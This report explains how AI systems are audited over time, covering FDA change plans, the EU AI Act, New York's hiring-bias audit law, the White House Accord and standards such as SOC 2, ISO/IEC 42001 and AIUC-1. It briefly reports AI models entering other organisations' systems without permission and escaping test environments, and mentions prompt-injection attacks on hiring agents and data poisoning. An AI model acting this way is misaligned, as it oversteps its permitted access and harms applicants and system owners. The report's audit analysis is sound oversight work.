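Researchers introduced continuous auditing in 1989 because auditors needed information sooner than periodic audits could supply it. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applies the idea to AI and defines continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continually checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards.

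For the screening service, the auditor's software might calculate selection rates every day, rerun the reference test whenever the model changes, and confirm that the model in use is the one a manager approved. The auditor would learn about version 14 on 1 February instead of a year later.

The provider's engineers may already calculate the same figures. If they also choose the threshold, receive the alarms and can switch them off, this is management's own monitoring, even if the figures are copied into a monthly report. In a continuous audit, the auditor sets the threshold, gets the data directly from the system and receives every alarm.

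Minkkinen and colleagues scored several dozen auditing tools and frameworks on six criteria:

- They work in nearly real time.
- They repeat the audit regularly.
- They collect data.
- They work automatically.
- They use criteria set in advance.
- They serve a legal requirement.

About half met no more than two criteria, and only about a fifth met five or six. Some of the middling scores are generous. Australia's AI ethics framework met four criteria but was neither real-time nor regularly repeated, and the researchers consider both essential, along with automation. The review is four years old, so auditors may have better tools now.

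The researchers think continuous auditing suits internal auditors better because it requires constant access to the system. Getting that access is a practical obstacle for external auditors, but it doesn't rule them out. The researchers quote a 1999 AICPA definition in which independent auditors issue a series of reports during or shortly after the events they cover. A provider could give an outside firm a permanent feed of its results.

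Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the software tests for a difference between men and women every day at the usual 5% significance level, an unbiased service will still set off about 18 alarms a year. The auditor can demand stronger evidence before acting, but will then take longer to detect real faults.

Software cannot check a principle such as "be fair" until someone turns it into a measurable rule. Even if the software reports a poor selection ratio within days, someone still has to find the cause.

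### Approving changes in advance: medical devices in the United States

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every month would struggle to wait for a new decision each time. In December 2022, Congress amended the law to let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device.

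The latest guidance on these plans for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance. The recommendations are not binding, but companies that get a plan authorised have to follow it. A plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the company intends to make and the performance it expects.
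- **The modification protocol** explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the impact assessment should cover the changes both individually and together.

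If a change is in the description and the company follows the protocol, it documents the change and releases it without a new submission. This applies to updates by staff and to software that updates itself. If the change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new submission.

In the FDA's 2024 edition, a model's failure to reach a pass mark in its tests is an example of a deviation from the plan. A company that released the device anyway would generally be breaking the law, and the FDA could have the device seized.

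Two of the recommendations would be useful for any AI service. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so that a model cannot pass by doing well only at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The company should also tell users that the device has a change plan and what has changed, for example in a version history. A customer reading an old audit report could then at least see how many versions had been released since.

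### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act classifies software for screening job applicants as high-risk. The provider will have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, but the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until late 2027 at the earliest.

Article 3 of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system should then count as new and undergo a new assessment.

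Article 43 makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system and its performance does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to a retailer that buys a service to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department later uses it to choose employees for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and introduces an analysis of candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. A company that makes such a modification may also legally become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties.

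Other changes are harder to classify. Schnurr gives four examples:

- The retailer uses the service for all its jobs.
- It retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cutoff, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly affects accuracy.

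Whether a change calls for a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote in the initial one, so the provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.) In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the subject.

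Monthly retraining by engineers may not fall under the exception for learning systems, because *Recital 128* describes those systems as adapting automatically. The provider could still argue that retraining it had planned was not a substantial modification. The FDA's guidance is clearer because it covers both automatic and manual updates.

Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a deeper objection, doubting that anyone can predict how a complex model will change before seeing the new data. They know of no technique for setting reliable limits on the change in advance, and are sceptical that one will appear soon. If Article 43 requires providers to predict the new performance, few could honestly meet that requirement.

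A provider can commit to a test without predicting the result. It trains the new model, runs the test, and keeps the old model if the new one fails. The FDA's pass marks work this way. The approach is safest when there is time to test between training and release. A service that adjusts itself after each decision a recruiter makes would need an automatic test before each adjustment took effect.

### A change plan for the screening service

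The following invented plan uses the FDA's three parts, although the FDA does not regulate hiring software.

| Part | What the provider writes |
|---|---|
| Planned change | "On the first of each month, we will release a model retrained on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of model, the inputs and the types of job will stay the same." |
| Data | "Two people will label a random 5% of new applications separately. If they disagree on more than one in ten, we will not train on that month's data." |
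| Tests | "The new model must rank at least 90% of the reference pairs correctly. Its selection ratio must be at least 0.84 on applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women, at employers whose data we did not use for training." |
| Release | "A manager outside the development team will approve the results. We will store the old model and add the new one to a public version history." |
| Impact | "The model will keep up with new qualifications and job titles. It may also learn from decisions that its own scores influenced, so recruiters will judge 5% of applications without seeing a score." |
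| Outside the plan | "We will call the auditor before releasing a new LLM, adding video analysis or offering the service for promotions." |

The measured selection ratio has to be at least 0.84, rather than 0.80, to allow for sampling error. If the service shortlists 40% of the men, a measured ratio of 0.84 in a test of this size gives about 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 0.80. If the service shortlisted a smaller share of applicants, the test would need more applications.

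In the twelve-month example, the auditor would assess the plan once, check that the provider followed it for all twelve versions, and repeat the tests on three of them. A customer who read the report in February could find version 14's test results in the version history. The auditor would not have checked those results, but would have reported on how reliably the provider ran the same tests in 2026. Together, the results and the report are much better evidence than a report on version 12 alone.

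### Cost, independence and small steps

Providers may not be able to afford a full audit every month, but they could do one a year and rerun the automated tests monthly with a short review. If a full audit costs $200,000 and each rerun with its review costs $5,000, this schedule would cost $260,000 a year, compared with $2.4 million for twelve full audits. Even $260,000 is too much for some services, and the Institute for Future Initiatives recommends matching the amount of audit work to the risk. A tool that only removes duplicate applications may need only an occasional check of its change records.

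Frequent contact can also make auditors less independent. If the provider waits for the auditor's approval before every release, the auditor is doing a manager's job and will later have to judge their own decisions. The provider should run its own tests and decide whether to release, while the auditor tests separately and reports the results.

It also matters who accepts the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the company can use it. By contrast, Article 3 of the EU's AI Act refers to a conformity assessment "carried out by the provider", so a provider might write a generous plan and then judge it adequate itself. An employer buying the service could ask for an outside auditor's opinion on the plan.

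Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a plan allows the selection ratio to fall by up to 0.02 from one version to the next. A ratio that starts at 0.92 could fall to 0.68 after twelve updates, even though every update passed. The provider should compare each new version with the last one the auditor tested, as well as with the previous month's. A fixed minimum, such as the 0.84 in the invented plan, also prevents such a decline.

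American medical device law has a similar safeguard. A company can get some new devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change plan, the company must compare the new device with the version from before any changes made under that plan, according to the FDA's 2024 edition. Planned updates therefore do not automatically become the standard for later devices.

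A change that stays within its own plan can also damage another system. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another that uses those estimates to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the risk estimates now mean something slightly different, so the warning system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

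The same could happen if a chatbot summarised interviews for the screening service. An update that made the summaries shorter might pass all the chatbot's tests and still lower some applicants' scores. The change plan should require the chatbot's maker to send each new version to the screening provider before release, so the provider can rerun its own tests on the new summaries.

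## What external audit requirements have produced in practice

An employer in New York City that relied on the screening service would have to get an outside audit. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has required one since 5 July 2023 for software that screens people for jobs or promotions. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Researchers and officials have had more than three years to study the requirement's effects.

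### What New York requires

Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. Langley summarises these duties in *NYC Local Law 144*, written for Bias Audit USA, a vendor in this market.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, the same ratios that the four-fifths rule uses. The city's rules require them for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can matter a great deal, as in these invented results:

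| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.82 |
| White women | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.64 |

The service shortlists 40% of all men and 36% of all women, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.90. An auditor who looked only at sex and race separately would miss the low shortlisting rate for Black women.

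When a tool gives a score instead of a decision, as many do, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median for all applicants and compares those shares. This method is simple, but it can make a tool look fairer than it is when employers use a stricter cutoff. If about 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.82. If the scores also follow bell curves like those in the earlier example of cutoffs, a cutoff that only 10% of men pass would give a ratio of 0.63.

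The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the law does not require the auditor to have a licence or any particular training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors also have to work out for themselves how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the employer discloses the omission.

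The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figure in a lawsuit. The requirement would still have helped in the earlier example, where a manager approved 25 releases and nobody compared men with women, because someone would have had to make that comparison.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

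Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted what the law requires, and note what looking for these postings was like for an ordinary job applicant. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The students found no report for 95% of employers, but a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have posted a report that the students didn't find. It may also use a tool but decide that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside the application can easily decide that it doesn't need an audit.

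Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

The study shows that the public cannot use published reports to check whether employers obey the law. This is a serious weakness because the law was meant to work through publication. A simple remedy would be to require every employer to post a statement, even those that use no covered tool, so that a missing statement would itself be a violation.

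The posted reports probably understate the bias in hiring software. Nearly all of those in the study had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 has good reasons to drop it, or to ask its lawyers whether the law covers it, before publishing anything. The posted reports are therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how much bias hiring software has in general.

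*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also cites a low count of nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. The reports may also do little for the people they are meant to protect. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who finds a report learns only how groups fared in the past.

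### What the auditors say

Auditors who have worked under the law report difficulty getting data from the companies involved, and they disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company, Eticas, audits algorithms and built software for these audits, review audits done by others. The areas they say need attention include data requirements, data reliability, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself.

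Unreliable data can make the reported ratio wrong. Suppose 1,000 applicants state that they are white, 600 state that they are Black, and 400 do not answer. The service shortlists 40% of the first group and 34% of the second, so the auditor reports a ratio of 0.85. If all 400 were Black and the service shortlisted 20% of them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 28.4% and the ratio 0.71. The published summary must state how many people the auditor could not place in a group, but a reader cannot tell from that number which ratio is right.

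Some auditors want to do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for a Local Law 144 audit that go beyond calculating the ratios. Such an audit would be better, but an employer can lawfully buy a cheaper one that contains only the ratios, and applicants may see little difference between the two.

### The State Comptroller checks the city

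New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in a December 2025 report, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's reasons included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether companies complied.

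The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to Langley. The sample is too small to estimate how many employers break the law across the city, but the difference shows that the department's low count of violations was due more to inadequate checks than to employers' compliance.

According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants were often unaware that a tool had screened them. Complaints are therefore a poor way to enforce the law, because the applicants with the most reason to complain, those who received no notice, don't know there is anything to complain about.

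Fines can hardly deter employers under these conditions. They start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year of violations could in theory cost more than $500,000. But an employer that expects nobody to notice has little financial reason to pay for an audit, because it will probably never be fined.

The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help the city catch employers that hide a covered tool, but they would not widen the law's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that this scope was too narrow to change much of what employers do.

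Illinois instead prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice of AI use, under amendments to its Human Rights Act in force since 1 January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer is therefore responsible for discriminatory results, whereas a New York employer can satisfy the audit law by publishing poor audit results. The two approaches could work well together, since an audit report would help an Illinois applicant who is trying to prove discrimination.

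### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses some of the gaps in New York's law. It is clearer about who needs an audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines covered, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The Act also has stricter rules on independence. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the platform has one month to adopt a plan in response, and must justify ignoring any recommendation. It then has to publish the audit report and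 its response.

Some audited duties concern recommender systems, which choose and rank the posts, videos or products each user sees. Article 38 requires the platform to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can test this by choosing that option on two accounts with very different histories and comparing the results. Article 27 requires the platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations in its terms and conditions. This is harder to audit because the auditor has to compare a few paragraphs of plain language with a model that nobody can fully interpret.

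Platforms must also assess wider risks, such as harm to children or to elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The Act sets no numerical threshold for meeting this standard. A platform could therefore deserve a positive opinion on Articles 27 and 38 while its recommendations still harmed some users, just as a screening provider can have excellent release records but a selection ratio of 0.70.

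The platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. In some cases, auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating at the time. Auditors have reason to be cautious there, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers then get no opinion on the points where a regulator already has doubts. Article 37 at least requires auditors to explain what they could not assess and why, so a careful reader can see what the audit left out.

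### The White House Accord

Both of these audit regimes are based on law. In the United States, the developers of the most capable models have made a promise instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

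*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits that the companies agreed to. The accord's language on hacking follows incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

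The companies set no dates in September, but on 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer | What the companies agreed in September | Dates from December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure models do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
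| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

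The structure is sound and close to what Gomez and colleagues and the Institute of Internal Auditors recommend. The schedule is less reassuring, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have to accept the job without knowing the criteria. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the auditor has anything to report.

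Stan points out that no one has agreed on a date for finishing an audit. If the controls are in place on 31 January and the auditor wants to see them work for six months, as in a short type 2 report, the period will end on 31 July 2027. An earlier report would probably have to be closer to type 1.

The description of the external auditor's job has also changed. In September, the job was to assess whether the controls work. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An outside firm that monitored the models every day would be doing management's job, which would weaken its independence. The statement may be loosely worded, but each company's contract with its auditor will have to define the auditor's role.

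### Who counts as an auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope and get a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and an independent check on the quality of the auditors' work.

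Schellman sells AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it customers and shut out cheaper rivals. An auditor at A-LIGN, another commercial firm, makes a similar demand in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and openly acknowledges a commercial benefit, which is that a credible market would protect auditors who work properly from competitors who undercut them.

The objection is still right. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both an accounting firm that inspects approval records and a research group that tries to make the model misbehave, and the two would produce quite different reports. New York's experience also supports the objection, because auditors there disagreed about who was legitimate even though the city's rules defined independence. The self-interest matters more for the remedy. Requiring existing accreditation might exclude a small group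 with the best tests for deceptive models, and Desai accepts that assurance professionals are not automatically able to judge a model's behaviour.

### The case for starting voluntarily

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and wants AI companies to police themselves, and that the vice president also prefers working with the companies to regulating them.

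Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the best case for this approach, describing the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree to, rather than the only thing the companies will do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has argued for developing the most capable models more slowly, also called it "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

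The case for starting with voluntary audits has some merit. Nobody has much experience auditing these companies, and a law written now might lock in a poor method for years. A voluntary round could show what access auditors need and which tests are worth the money. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord allows the measures to become law later.

But lawmakers can learn from a trial only if they can see the results. Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to a board committee, and if the companies publish nothing, outsiders will know little more than that six audits took place. The Accord also has no penalty for a company that misses a date, narrows the scope or replaces an auditor who criticizes it. Each company could make the trial much more useful by publishing the name of its auditor, the scope of the work and the conclusion, even if it kept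 the technical details secret.

### State laws and a federal draft

In 2026, Illinois, California and Virginia enacted measures that go beyond voluntary audits. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) proposed audits by licensed "independent verification organizations" in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

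| Measure | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models must have an independent audit every year | Law |
| California SB 813 | A state agency must bring together working groups to set standards for outside verifiers | Law |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must join a state register before offering or carrying out audits | Law |
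| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission must study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation | Law, but licensing would need another bill |
| Federal draft | Licensed organisations would audit frontier developers | Discussion draft from June 2026, not law |

Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to be audited. Its law also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, which the Accord lacks. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a report before they release a new or modified frontier model. These reports partly fill the gap between yearly audits, though they are issued by the developer, not the auditor.

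If auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company that promises little will find the audit easy to pass. Google's SMACTR procedure had the same weakness, because the company under audit chose the principles used to judge it.

California and Virginia have started with the auditors. A register shows who does this work and perhaps makes it possible to remove someone who does it badly. It shows that the people on it are competent only if they have to meet a standard to join, and California's working groups have yet to write the state's standard.

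The federal draft has the most ambitious criterion. The auditor would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack. The draft would cover developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had, together with their affiliates, more than $50 million in revenue the year before.

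This is the right question, but auditors may be unable to answer it consistently. Suppose two auditors agree that a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. One puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion, and approves the precautions. The other puts it at 25%, which gives $25 billion, and rejects them. By contrast, anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation New York's auditors make, but it covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

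The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so it could displace the Illinois audits if Congress passed it in that form.

The screening provider would probably fall outside all of the rules for frontier developers, because it rents its LLM or trains a much smaller model. Its LLM supplier might be audited every year in Illinois, and the provider could then truthfully tell employers that an independent auditor had examined the supplier. But that audit would have dealt with catastrophic risks, so an employer in New York City would still need someone to calculate the impact ratios.

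## What an assurance standard for AI services would contain

Suppose an employer in New York City is choosing between two screening services. Both have the bias audit the city requires, but one provider also offers a SOC 2 report and the other has an ISO certificate. The employer can't tell from these documents which service is fairer or which auditor did more work, because the auditors examined different things against different criteria.

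A shared assurance standard could make such documents comparable. In the 2020 session, Tomoharu Hase set out what assurance on AI would need, according to the Japan Deep Learning Association:

- A level of assurance that the provider, the auditor and the users of the report have all agreed on.
- Evaluation criteria for the service or its controls.
- An assurance standard in the narrow sense, meaning rules for how the auditor plans, gathers evidence, concludes and reports.
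- Auditors with the right skills.
- Independence and quality control, so that results don't vary from one audit firm to another.
- Reports with the same content and format.

An assurance standard sets out how auditors test a service against criteria, and is separate from the criteria themselves. For example, one criterion might be that the service must shortlist women at no less than 0.80 times the rate for men. The assurance standard would contain the rules on how many applications to test and what to do if some applicants did not state their sex.

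Hase thought that SOC reports already provided an assurance standard and report templates, but that nobody had criteria specific to AI systems. The situation has since changed, though unevenly.

| Component | September 2020 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed level | Reasonable or limited assurance, as for other subjects | The same, plus a proposed scale of four levels for frontier AI companies |
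| Evaluation criteria | None specific to AI systems | Published for AI management and AI agents, and in draft for SOC 2 |
| Assurance standard | General rules such as ISAE 3000, and the rules for SOC reports | The same, with the American rules under revision |
| Auditors' skills | General rules for accountants and certifiers | Specific rules for certifiers of AI management, and accreditation for auditors of AI agents |
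| Independence and quality control | Strict rules for accountants | The same for accountants, but other auditors' rules depend on the scheme |
| Report format | SOC templates | SOC templates, but no format that all AI audits share |

The largest remaining gap is in the criteria for a service's behaviour. New York's rules specify how to calculate the ratio between groups but set no minimum, and no candidate below contains a generally accepted criterion for how fair a hiring service has to be.

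### The candidates

The table includes SOC 2+ and AIUC-1. SOC 2+ is a SOC 2 report with criteria added from another organisation. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify organisations against it.

| Candidate | Subject matter | Tests | Renewal | Main gap for the screening service |
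|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Anything that people can judge against suitable criteria | The auditor designs them | None fixed | Contains no AI criteria |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Inspection and testing of controls | Usually yearly | Fairness is not a category |
| SOC 2+ | The same controls, plus whatever the added criteria cover | Depends on the added criteria | Usually yearly | Someone has to write good criteria |
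| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Review of documents, then of how the system works in practice | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | No required test of the scores |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body | Assessment by an accreditation body | Regular reassessment | Does not examine the provider |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its controls | Attacks on the agent and a review of controls | Yearly, with quarterly retests | Written for agents, not scoring models |
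| AICPA and AIUC certification | AI systems and agents | Combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 | Still in a pilot | Little experience so far |
| European standards | Compliance with the EU's AI Act | For hiring software, the provider's own assessment | New assessment after a substantial modification | Employer gets no independent report |

### General rules and SOC 2+

Audit firms can provide assurance on AI without waiting for an AI standard. PwC UK now offers independent assurance on organisations' controls around AI systems, using standards from bodies such as the IAASB. This is the kind of work Hase expected audit firms to accept. ISAE 3000 sets rules for evidence and reporting. It requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but does not supply them, so two firms could follow it properly and still examine quite different things.

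The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants announced in February that its Auditing Standards Board had voted to seek comments on new attestation standards, the general rules for examining claims other than financial statements (AICPA, 2026). It cited sustainability information and other emerging areas, including digital assets and cybersecurity, as reasons. A better general standard would also help AI auditors, but they would still have to find criteria for evaluating AI services.

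Hase suggested SOC 2+ as a shortcut. It requires writing only the AI criteria, because the rest already exists. But the provider also has to satisfy the ordinary SOC 2 criteria, which makes the report harder to get. This is probably worth it for the screening service, because the provider stores interview recordings and a good fairness result means little if an engineer can change the prompt the next day without approval. For a small tool that only removes duplicate applications, meeting the ordinary criteria could cost more than the AI part of the audit.

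The ordinary SOC 2 criteria may soon cover more AI as well. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists the new AI subjects in the October draft:

- AI governance and model monitoring
- Prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data
- Disclosure of AI-generated output
- Management of training data
- Risks from automated decisions

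These are "points of focus", the AICPA's term for considerations that help people apply a criterion, and they are not separate requirements. An auditor considering automated decisions may well ask whether the screening provider compares its results for men and women, but the provider does not have to reach any particular ratio to satisfy the list.

If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. Until then, a SOC 2 report can include very little about AI and still meet the requirements. A separate draft, which O'Bannon reported in November, covers how a provider describes its system and matters for the report format. A description that named the LLM supplier, the model version and the date of the last retraining would help an employer more than extra detail about passwords.

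### ISO certificates

A management system is an organisation's set of policies, responsibilities and routines for reaching its goals and correcting mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes one for AI. To follow it, the screening provider would have to assess the risks of its service, assign responsibility for them, and review whether its measures work.

The audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the first usually takes one or two days, during which the auditor reads documents and meets the people who run the system. The second typically follows four to 12 weeks later and tests whether the organisation manages its AI risks as the documents describe. If more than six months pass between the stages, the auditor may have to repeat the first.

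The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A provider that retrains monthly would release 36 versions in that time, which is fine if the reader understands what the certificate covers. But an organisation largely sets its own AI objectives under the standard, so two certified providers may have promised very different things about fairness.

ISO/IEC 42006 addresses the concern that a certifier may know management systems but not AI. It adds requirements for certification bodies, including requirements on their auditors' knowledge. ISO published it in July 2025, after certification had begun. The audit firm Sensiba reports that ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. An employer given an early certificate could therefore reasonably ask who did the audit and when.

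### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what a system does. The voice AI company ElevenLabs describes it as having 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The controls depend on what the agent can do, and the testing includes thousands of simulated attacks. For the upgraded screening service, which searches the web and emails rejections, an attack might be a web page containing instructions to reject every other applicant.

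The Cloud Security Alliance explains why agents might need their own standard. A developer can often retrain a model to correct a mistake, but an agent that takes a wrong action may already have accessed private data or started a process in another system. Older governance frameworks did not focus on this risk.

AIUC-1 is also better suited to retraining than a three-year certificate, because its tests are repeated every quarter. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns that the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also recommends checking for ISO/IEC 42001, because it covers the management around the agent, while AIUC-1 covers the agent.

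The consulting and accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. CFO Dive quotes Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG calling the certification "evidence of rigor" but not immunity from risk. She is right, because an agent can resist thousands of attacks and still misunderstand an expert with an unusual accent if nobody has tested for that.

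Independence is harder to judge. AIUC develops the standard and issues the certificate, while a separate firm does the audit. Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, audited the audit software company Fieldguide (2026). AIUC is also involved in insuring certified agents, which gives it a reason to want good tests, but earning money from certificates also gives it a reason to want more of them. ElevenLabs holds a certificate and is also a technical contributor to the standard. Standards bodies need people who build the technology, but readers should know which contributors are also being certified.

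In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, which is very close to the SOC 2+ that Hase had in mind. That page also says the two organisations have launched the certification, but the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

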